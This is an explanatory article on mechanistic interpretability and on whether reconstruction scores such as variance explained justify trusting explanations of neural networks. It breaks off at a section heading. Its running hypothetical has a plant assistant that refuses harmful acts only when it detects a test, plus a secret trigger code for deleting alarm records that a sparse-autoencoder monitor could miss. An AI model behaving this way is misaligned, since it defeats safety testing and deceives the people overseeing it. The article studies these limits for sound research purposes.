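# Reconstruction loss and causal faithfulness as grounds for trusting explanations of neural networks

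## Background: activations, explanations and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that studies the computations inside neural networks to explain what the networks do. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the network performs well. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They can inspect the parameters and every intermediate number in a run, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), someone could know all of the arithmetic and still not know how the network solves a problem.

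Explanations are meant to make a network's arithmetic understandable. An explanation can be a list of properties the network represents, a simpler component that stands in for part of it, an English sentence, or a small algorithm. Researchers test explanations in two broad ways. They can use the explanation to reconstruct the network's activations or outputs and measure the error, which is called reconstruction loss. They can also change something inside the network as it runs and check whether the effects match the explanation's predictions, which gives evidence about whether the explanation is causally faithful.

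### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then modifies the vector at every position. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The vector that the network holds at one layer and one position is an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for lay readers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes activations as the "long lists of numbers" between the words that go in and the words that come out.

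The layers work by addition. Each contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these computes a vector and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

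Substituting each layer into the next gives the stream as one long sum:

$$h_{\ell} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

The activation after layer 20 is therefore the embedding $h_0$ plus forty contributions, and a researcher can ask what any one of them added. A later block can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. When researchers say that a block "reads from" and "writes to" the stream, they mean only that it multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input and adds its output back in.

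Attention blocks carry information from one position to another. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" initially contains no information about France, so the model can answer correctly only if attention brings that information over. Each attention block has several heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to, and takes the dot product of the query with each key. It scales the results and converts them into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back down. The survey *Understanding AI from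 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing information, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

### Features as directions

There is no reason to expect each number in a residual stream activation to mean something by itself. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream's coordinates, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate has a special status. Inside an MLP, the coordinates (its neurons) do have a special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that, to a human reader, seem unrelated.

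So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across all the coordinates, and activations can lie at different distances along it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites the best-known illustration, from older work on word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of cats. Activations for cats all lie far along directions such as furriness and pointy-earedness, so they end up close together in activation space.

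A feature here is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, usually as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks do represent features this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with making the phrase common in machine learning. The hypothesis is attractive for two reasons. A layer typically begins with a linear operation, so it can pick up a feature stored as a direction with a single weighted sum. A space of many dimensions also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a network's use of that room superposition, and it causes some interference between features.

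Under the hypothesis, activations depend linearly on features, but the features may be complicated functions of the text. The word "feature" is also hard to define exactly, and the survey uses it for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Many of the field's tools still assume it, including the sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs activations from a few directions at a time.

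### Reading and intervening

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the direction $\varphi = (0.6, 0.8)$ marks harmful requests, and a request produces the activation $h = (3, 1)$. Reading the feature means computing the projection of $h$ on $\varphi$, which is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. Researchers rarely know the direction in advance, so they collect activations from labelled examples and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. For example, a probe might predict from the activation whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

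A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe can also detect a correlate of the property instead of the property itself, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

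To find out what the network uses, researchers intervene by setting part of it to a chosen value as it runs and observing the effect. The reasoning comes from the interventionist account of causation in philosophy, which holds that one thing directly causes another if and only if some possible change to the first would change the second with everything else fixed. Three interventions are common in the literature.

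Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity to test whether its output depends on that part. In the small example, subtracting $2.6\,\varphi$ from $h$ leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose projection on $\varphi$ is zero. Researchers also ablate whole neurons or attention heads by setting them to zero or to their average value. One could remove the direction that carries grammatical number and check whether the model still chooses "are" after "the keys". If it no longer does, the direction mattered, though removing it may also have damaged other features that share the same neurons. If nothing changes, the model may still normally use the direction, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

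Patching replaces a value with one from a different run. Millière and Buckner explain it with capitals. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. Then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but swap in the stored value at one component. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that component carries information that affects the answer. Barez and colleagues write the effect of such a replacement as

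$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the ordinary run on input $x$, the second term is the same run with part $S$ set to the reference value $\tilde{h}_S$, and $M$ is a score taken from the output. Let $M$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Berlin". If it stands at $-6$ on the Germany prompt and at $+1$ after the patch, the effect is $-7$, a large push towards Paris. Setting $\tilde{h}_S$ to zero or to an average turns the same formula into a measure of ablation. Patching in a value from another input also goes by the name of interchange intervention, especially where the aim is to compare a network with a small algorithm.

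Steering adds a direction to an activation, usually in an amount the researcher can vary. Adding $2\varphi$ to $h$ gives $(4.2, 2.6)$ and raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6. A common way to find a steering vector is to average the activations on requests that the model declines, then subtract the average on matched requests that it carries out. The researcher can then add this vector while the model answers a request for a soup recipe, and see whether it declines that too. A change in behaviour shows that the vector has causal influence, but not how it produces the change, since one vector can alter several features at once.

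### What an explanation can claim

Suppose a model works as an assistant with access to a chemical plant's computers. During a safety test, someone tells it to delete the plant's alarm records, and it declines. One possible explanation is that it follows a harm rule and declines whenever the act is harmful. Another is that it follows a test rule and declines a harmful act only if the situation seems to be a test. The two rules lead to different behavior only when the act is harmful and the model does not think it is being tested.

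That is the combination that matters once the model is in use. Safety testing relies on the assumption that a model behaves in deployment much as it does under evaluation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) discusses one threat to this assumption, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated rather than deployed. A model following the test rule could pass every test it recognised and delete the records afterwards.

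Explanations of the refusal differ in how much they claim. A claim about content concerns what information an activation contains, for instance that the vector at the last position carries information on whether the request is harmful and whether the situation is a test. Such a claim could be true whichever rule the model follows, because test prompts are often worded a little differently from ordinary ones, and the information might be present even if the model doesn't use it. Following earlier work in philosophy, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more before saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry the information, and the model must use it. It must also be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property, so patching the "test" state into an ordinary conversation should make the model more likely to treat the conversation as a test.

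Even then, calling the state a belief, as in "the model believes that this is a test", is already an explanation and needs evidence. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, observe that a state which tracks the difference between test and deployment might encode only how artificial the prompt is or the formatting typical of benchmarks.

A claim about a component describes what it computes from its input. For example, a particular MLP might take in the direction for harm and add a direction that leads to refusal. This claim is more informative than one about content because it describes a transformation, but it too could hold under either rule. The MLP might add the refusal direction only when the direction for "test" is also present, and a researcher who had studied it only on test prompts would never have seen a case where that direction was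 absent.

Only a claim about the algorithm identifies which of the two rules produces the behaviour. It describes the steps from request to refusal, at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, above the matrix multiplications that carry them out. It also implies what would happen in cases nobody has observed, including the one on which the rules disagree. Interventions on the state that marks a test could in principle show which rule the model uses, but a drop in refusals after steering would not be enough. Feng and colleagues point out that the steering vector may overlap with representations that drive refusal directly, in which case refusals would fall whether or not recognising a test had contributed to them.

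### Plausible and faithful explanations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers study this text, but it may not show what caused the answer. The rubric for evaluation awareness in *Value Leakage* (2026) classifies "I shouldn't help with this because it violates my guidelines" as reasoning about policy, and counts a remark as evaluation awareness only if it connects the request to a test. Yet a model that refuses because it recognises a test might still write the sentence about guidelines. Asking the model afterwards whether the exchange was a test helps little because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes, the answer does not reveal whether the model had recognised a test while it was dealing with the original request.

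Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it would lead the judge to trust the model for reasons unrelated to how it made the prediction.

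They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. Usefulness doesn't measure faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misreported what the model had relied on.

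If human approval is not an adequate test of an explanation, some measurement has to replace it, but the word "faithful" is ambiguous. Many papers call an explanation faithful when it yields the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's internal mechanisms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) keeps the distinction but notes that, although a model's layers are the natural places to look for steps, the boundaries between layers may not fall where an intelligible step begins or ends. Mechanistic faithfulness is the stronger property that an explanation describes the computation the network performs, rather than another one with the same results.

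Accounts differ on how to recognise a faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as a match, over a stated set of inputs, between the intermediate activations that the explanation gives at each layer and those of the model. For Šekrst and Geld, an explanation is faithful when it assigns a state the role that the state actually plays in producing the output. They hold that interventions test this and that reconstructing an activation does not. The two accounts can disagree, because an explanation may match the activations on every input examined and still assign them the wrong role. This would happen if it gave harm as the reason for a refusal when the model was following the test rule.

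Neither kind of measurement is likely to give a yes-or-no answer. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, because simplifying loses information. They call instead for degrees of faithfulness, assessed for particular models, tasks and regions of input. But if an explanation reconstructs 90% of the variance in a set of activations, or correctly predicts the results of 90% of interventions, we still need to determine what that score justifies believing about what the activations contain, what the components compute, and which rule the model will follow when it no longer classifies its situation as a test.

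## Reconstruction error on activations

A figure such as 90% of variance explained usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers run a language model over a large body of text, store its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry has a direction, and the SAE assigns it a strength for each input, which is zero for most entries. Researchers hope the directions match the network's own features, so that a person could label the entries and read what an activation contains.

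### The objective and the score

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which adds up the directions. For an activation $x$,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ holds one strength per entry, the function $\sigma$ turns many of them into zeros, and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as

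$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\,\big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Other designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active entries instead. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The choice affects how to interpret the strengths, because the penalty pulls all of them towards zero, including the correct ones. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a toy model, held each SAE's choice of entries fixed and refitted their strengths to minimise the reconstruction error alone. The strengths from an SAE trained with the penalty rose by 22.5% on average, while those from a TopK SAE hardly changed.

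The raw error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}.$$

If the average squared distance is 100 between activations and their mean, and 10 between activations and their reconstructions, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.90. Reconstructing every activation as the mean gives an FVE of zero.

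Reconstruction error is easy to optimise. The activations serve as their own labels, so no annotation is needed. The squared distance changes smoothly with the reconstruction, which suits gradient descent, and once the activations are saved, training doesn't need to run the language model's later layers. Researchers compute similar scores for explanations written in English and for transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. But because the calculation leaves out the later layers, the score cannot depend on how they use an activation.

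### Variance and importance

Suppose that the assistant at the chemical plant deletes alarm records whenever a certain maintenance code appears in its instructions. The network marks the code with a direction of its own, to which it adds a vector of length 10, and the code appears in 1 input out of 10,000. If this feature is independent of the others, it contributes

$$p(1-p)\,s^2 = 0.0001 \times 0.9999 \times 10^2 \approx 0.01$$

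to the variance. With a total variance of 100, an SAE that omits the feature loses about 0.0001 of FVE. A score of 0.9000 becomes 0.8999, and the missing part is the one that decides whether the model deletes the records.

Training also favours leaving out the maintenance code. An entry for the code would lower the average error by 0.01, while an entry for a feature of size 2 that appears in 1 input out of 100 would lower it by 0.04, so a dictionary of limited size has a lower error if it covers the more common feature. A researcher who looked at the largest errors instead of the average might notice a problem, because the squared error on an input with the code would be around 110 instead of the usual 10, but only if the sample contained the code. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would include it with a probability of about 63%, and if someone had planted the code as a secret, ordinary text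 might never contain it.

Conversely, a reconstruction can have a high FVE because it captures common features that don't affect the network's answer. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances 99 and 1, and the network's answer depends only on the sign of the second. A reconstruction that keeps only the first coordinate has an FVE of 0.99 but loses the information that determines the answer, while one that keeps only the second has an FVE of 0.01 and preserves every answer.

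Trained networks show imbalances of this kind. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), in which a small MLP learned to answer two separate yes-or-no questions about strings of binary inputs. One answer was a linear function of the input and the other was a highly nonlinear one, and the network got both right on all the held-out data. In the layer just before the output, the linear answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for only about 5%. Yet both had the same computational role, which the 2024 paper defines as a feature's contribution to the desired output once the network has computed its value. A reconstruction of that layer could therefore lose only about 5% of the variance but leave the network unable to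 answer one of its two questions.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed. How much variance a feature takes up therefore depends partly on the network's training history. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and in convolutional networks, which process images.

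They also use the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. An observer could record every number the computer held and still find no visible pattern corresponding to the quantities in the calculation. The example shows that a complete description of a system's states need not reveal what it computes, though nobody suggests that language models encrypt their activations.

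### What a small error guarantees

A small error does guarantee something about the output if the later layers can amplify a change by only a limited amount. Let $g$ be the part of the network after the layer in question. It is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if

$$\|g(u) - g(v)\|_2 \le L\,\|u - v\|_2$$

for all activations $u$ and $v$. Putting $x$ and $\hat{x}$ into this inequality and averaging gives

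$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\hat{x})\|_2^2 \;\le\; L^2\,(1 - \mathrm{FVE})\,V,$$

where $V$ is the total variance. With $V = 100$, an FVE of 0.9 and $L = 2$, a typical reconstruction error of 3.2 can change the output by at most 6.3. If the model's scores for deleting and declining differ by 15, a change of that size cannot reverse their order. The guarantee is weaker for the maintenance code. There the error is above 10, the output could change by more than 20, and the bound no longer rules out a reversal. An average error limits the average damage, and only a limit on the largest error would protect every input.

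For deep networks, $L$ is usually far too large for this to help. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, and the constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. A block with a constant of 2 that adds its output to the residual stream can therefore triple a change, and twenty such blocks could multiply it by $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion. Standard self-attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs.

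Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build transformers for which the guarantee would hold. They modified the attention blocks and limited the size of the weight matrices throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same kind. When they loosened the limits until their model matched the ordinary one's accuracy, the upper bound on its constant rose to $10^{264}$.

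That number combines the worst case of every component, and the model's actual behavior was much milder. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any of its activations was 160, while the ordinary model reached 148,480. Other methods give tighter bounds, although finding the exact constant is computationally hard. A researcher could also get a smaller number by bounding $L$ over a limited region of activation space, but would then have to show that activations and their reconstructions stay inside that region during use.

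Even a small $L$ would not be evidence about the network's mechanism. The bound depends only on the error, so two SAEs with equal errors get the same guarantee even if their dictionaries are entirely different. A file-compression method with no labelled entries would also get that guarantee if its error were the same.

### Different dictionaries with zero error

Different SAE dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations without error. Suppose a network adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation when a request is harmful and $(0, 1)$ when the situation seems to be a test, so that a harmful request during a test gives $(1, 1)$. A dictionary with one entry for each of the two features reconstructs all three activations perfectly, and so does a dictionary with a third entry along $(1, 1)$.

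The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary. If every direction has length 1, the smaller dictionary uses two entries with strengths adding up to 2 for the harmful test, and the larger one uses a single entry with a strength of about 1.41. Someone who read this joint entry as "harmful request inside a test" might take it as evidence that the model declines only during tests, even though the network had represented harm and testing separately. The reconstruction would be perfect whether the later layers used the two features separately or only in combination.

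Mathematicians knew of this problem before anyone applied dictionaries to language models. Korznikov and colleagues note that finding a sparse dictionary is computationally intractable in general and that weak assumptions do not single out one solution. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result from research on images, a proof that infinitely many models with entangled factors can generate any given dataset. A method can therefore pick out the intended factors only by building in further assumptions. For SAEs, the main such assumption is sparsity, and whether it is enough is partly an empirical question.

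### Tests with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested it on artificial activations whose features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They trained four kinds of SAE with ideal settings (a dictionary of 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time). They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

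In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had dictionary entries with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. So a sparse reconstruction can explain most of the variance with the wrong dictionary, and a small difference in how the SAE enforces sparsity can determine whether it finds the right one.

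The second version had common and rare features, as language does, with frequencies from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs reached an FVE of 0.71. Three of them recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If the dictionary that recovered 9% had found exactly the most common features, the rarest of them would have appeared about once in 39 inputs. For TopK's 43%, the rarest would have appeared about once in 1,100. The maintenance code, which appears once in 10,000 inputs, would then have been missing from every dictionary.

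Real features also occur together in patterns, which this test left out. A separate benchmark with correlated features gave a similar ordering, with TopK again matching the true directions best. On that benchmark, a BatchTopK SAE explained 80% of the variance, but the cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match averaged only 0.32.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the same researchers instead made parts of the SAE random and prevented training from correcting them. If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had discovered the network's features, these versions should have scored much worse than ordinary SAEs.

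One version kept its dictionary directions at their random starting values and trained everything else. A second let the directions move, but only if they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A third froze the encoder's random weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each entry. The researchers trained all of them on 500 million tokens, mainly with activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design with about 160 active entries.

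| Score | Fully trained | Random directions, fixed | Random directions, limited movement | Random encoder, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score is a probe's accuracy at recognising a concept, such as the language of a text, from a single entry, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing is an interchange intervention made through the dictionary. Researchers replace some of the strengths in the activation for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. For a fourth score, interpretability, one language model writes a description of an entry based on the texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it.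 The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and the trained ones 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say their baselines "match" trained SAEs. The close results come from different handicapped SAEs. The 0.69 for probing comes from the version with fixed directions, which does badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the version with limited movement, which does worse at probing. Over 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs, trained SAEs were also significantly better in all 30 on FVE, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing.

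Still, the result for limited movement is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of these scores. The researchers calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 entries reaching a given direction is below $10^{-315}$, so the success at editing cannot come from entries that each line up with one of the network's features. The editing test also trains a mask to select which strengths to swap. With so many entries available, the mask may be able to assemble "located in Japan" from directions that individually have nothing to do with countries. A good editing score therefore shows that some combination of entries has the right effect, which is not enough to justify labeling single entries.

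### Whether recovered features have effects

An SAE may also contain the right direction without using it. The decoder holds the directions, but the encoder determines when an entry is active, so comparing decoder directions can't detect this failure. Bal measured it in a toy network that packed 22 features into 8 dimensions, using one good TopK SAE and one deliberately poor one. In the poor SAE, the closest entry never became active for 17 of the 22 features (77%). In the good SAE, this happened for 2 features (9%), even though both closest entries had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with their features.

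The 77% is based on each feature's nearest entry, even when that entry was not very near. In a later run with fully reproducible training, 18 features in the poor SAE had a match above the usual threshold of 0.90, and 3 of those matches (17%) never became active. The good SAE again had 2 out of 22. In the good SAE, this happened because the toy network had stored some features as pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned one entry for the line they shared, and since strengths cannot be negative, the entry responded to only one of the pair. The comparison ignored sign, so it counted the entry as a match for both. A monitor built on that entry would miss the second feature completely, although Bal could still steer that feature by adding the direction with its sign reversed.

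Bal also checked a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an old, small language model, against 83 concepts. Only 7 concepts matched an entry above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those 7 entries never became active when its concept was present. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

Entries that do become active may have no effect either. In an earlier toy study, Menon and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages, including a fragment of English grammar, and found SAE entries that closely tracked grammatical concepts. One was active only on adjectives, but forcing it to values from strongly negative to strongly positive did not change the proportion of adjectives in the model's sentences. In a language of arithmetic expressions, they found an entry that was active exactly when one more expression was needed to finish a sequence,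 but changing it did not affect how many expressions the model wrote.

Larger models show the same gap between activity and effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) studies published SAEs for four of them, including GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Researchers usually look for the entries behind a behaviour by ranking them on how closely their strengths vary with it. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the entry that one such method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the entry ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

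Their paper shows how this can happen with an example in which two coordinates of an activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. Guo and colleagues also prove a general version. Ordinary prompts show how a network responds only along the directions in which its activations vary, so two networks could agree on every prompt but react in opposite ways to an edit along another direction. No statistic computed from the activations and outputs alone can distinguish the two networks.

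Researchers with access to the network can do better by using the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Among removals that had any effect, predictions from gradients had the right sign for 91% to 97%, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear probe. The probe's figures are below 50% mainly because the researchers counted its predictions of no change as wrong. It read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for entries that were active elsewhere. For most of the entries the researchers steered, however, the gradient's prediction failed when the added amount reached five times the entry's largest normal strength.

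### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether dictionaries that people find easier to interpret are also better for steering a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored interpretability with the same kind of description test as above. To measure steering, they added an entry's direction to the model's activations while it followed an instruction. A language model then judged whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

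They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of SAEs is in the same order in both and $-1$ if every pair is reversed. Tau was about 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Tau was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and was about zero or slightly negative among those with 520 or more active entries. When the researchers kept only the entries that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved greatly and its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

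### A basis for description

Despite these results, an SAE dictionary that rebuilds activations accurately could still be useful as a set of coordinates for reading a network's states, even if the network's computation uses different ones. A Fourier transform is useful in a similar way. It rewrites a sound recording as a sum of pure tones, which describe the sound exactly but not the instrument that made it, and an engineer can use them to find and remove an electrical hum. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Guo and colleagues still recommend discovery scores for finding candidate features, which researchers can then test by intervening.

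The defence is a good one for claims about content. If an entry is active on harmful requests to the plant's assistant and inactive on others, and this pattern holds on new requests, the operators can use it to flag conversations regardless of how later layers use the entry. Bal would limit SAE signals to roughly that role, choosing cases for closer review, and advises against letting them trigger automatic actions. But the evidence for such a monitor is its record at flagging harmful requests, and a high FVE adds little to that evidence.

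A high FVE also does not guarantee that what the dictionary leaves out is unimportant. When Guo and colleagues edit an entry, they add the remainder $x - \hat{x}$ back to the activation so that imperfect reconstruction does not disturb the model. This is sensible for studying one entry at a time. But if the dictionary has no entry for the maintenance code, the code's direction stays in the remainder, unlabeled, and still makes the model delete the records. Researchers could discover this only by running the model on an input that contains the code, with and without the remainder, and comparing its behavior.

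## Whether the output survives when parts are replaced or removed

Researchers can find out what a reconstruction has lost by replacing a layer's activation with its reconstruction and letting the later layers run as usual, which they call splicing in the reconstruction. This measures an error by its effect on the output rather than by the length of the error vector. Researchers can similarly test an explanation that a few components are responsible for a behaviour by removing everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains.

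### Loss recovered

The usual yardstick is the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Splicing nearly always raises the loss. To put the rise on a scale, researchers compare it with the damage done by setting the whole activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{splice}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{orig}}}.$$

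If the original loss is 2.0, the spliced loss 2.5 and the zero-ablated loss 12.0, the score is $9.5/10 = 95\%$. The score is high mostly because the zero-ablated loss is so large. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8, so zeroing the activation makes this model worse than uniform guessing, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Yet the splice lowers the typical probability of the right token from 0.135 to 0.082. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) instead divides the rise in loss by the original loss, which would give the same splice a score of 75%.

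Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with an SAE of 16 million entries they trained on GPT-4's activations. Splicing its reconstructions into GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation. They preferred to measure the training compute a model would need to match the spliced model's loss, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

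The conversion needs a curve that relates loss to compute. If loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, then a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 corresponds to keeping $(2.0/2.5)^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of the compute. With an exponent of $-0.10$, it would be about 11%. The figure is therefore only as accurate as the curve, which has to be drawn from the losses of smaller models. It still gives a better sense of scale than 95%, since it takes a large increase in compute to reduce loss slightly. Neither number shows what the spliced model has become worse at. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the field has no adequate measure of how reconstruction errors change the text a model writes.

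The loss also ignores every token except the one that came next. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5, "him" 0.4 and "the" 0.1, and after splicing the last two change places. If the text continues with "Mary", the loss is the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. With $P$ for the original probabilities and $Q$ for the spliced ones, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

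which is zero only when the two agree on every token, and about 0.42 here.

Both measures are averages, so, like the fraction of variance explained, they can barely change when errors occur only on rare inputs. If splicing removed the chemical plant's maintenance code and raised the loss by 5 on the one input in 10,000 that contains it, the average loss would rise by 0.0005. A score of 95% would drop by 0.005 percentage points.

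### Errors larger than random ones

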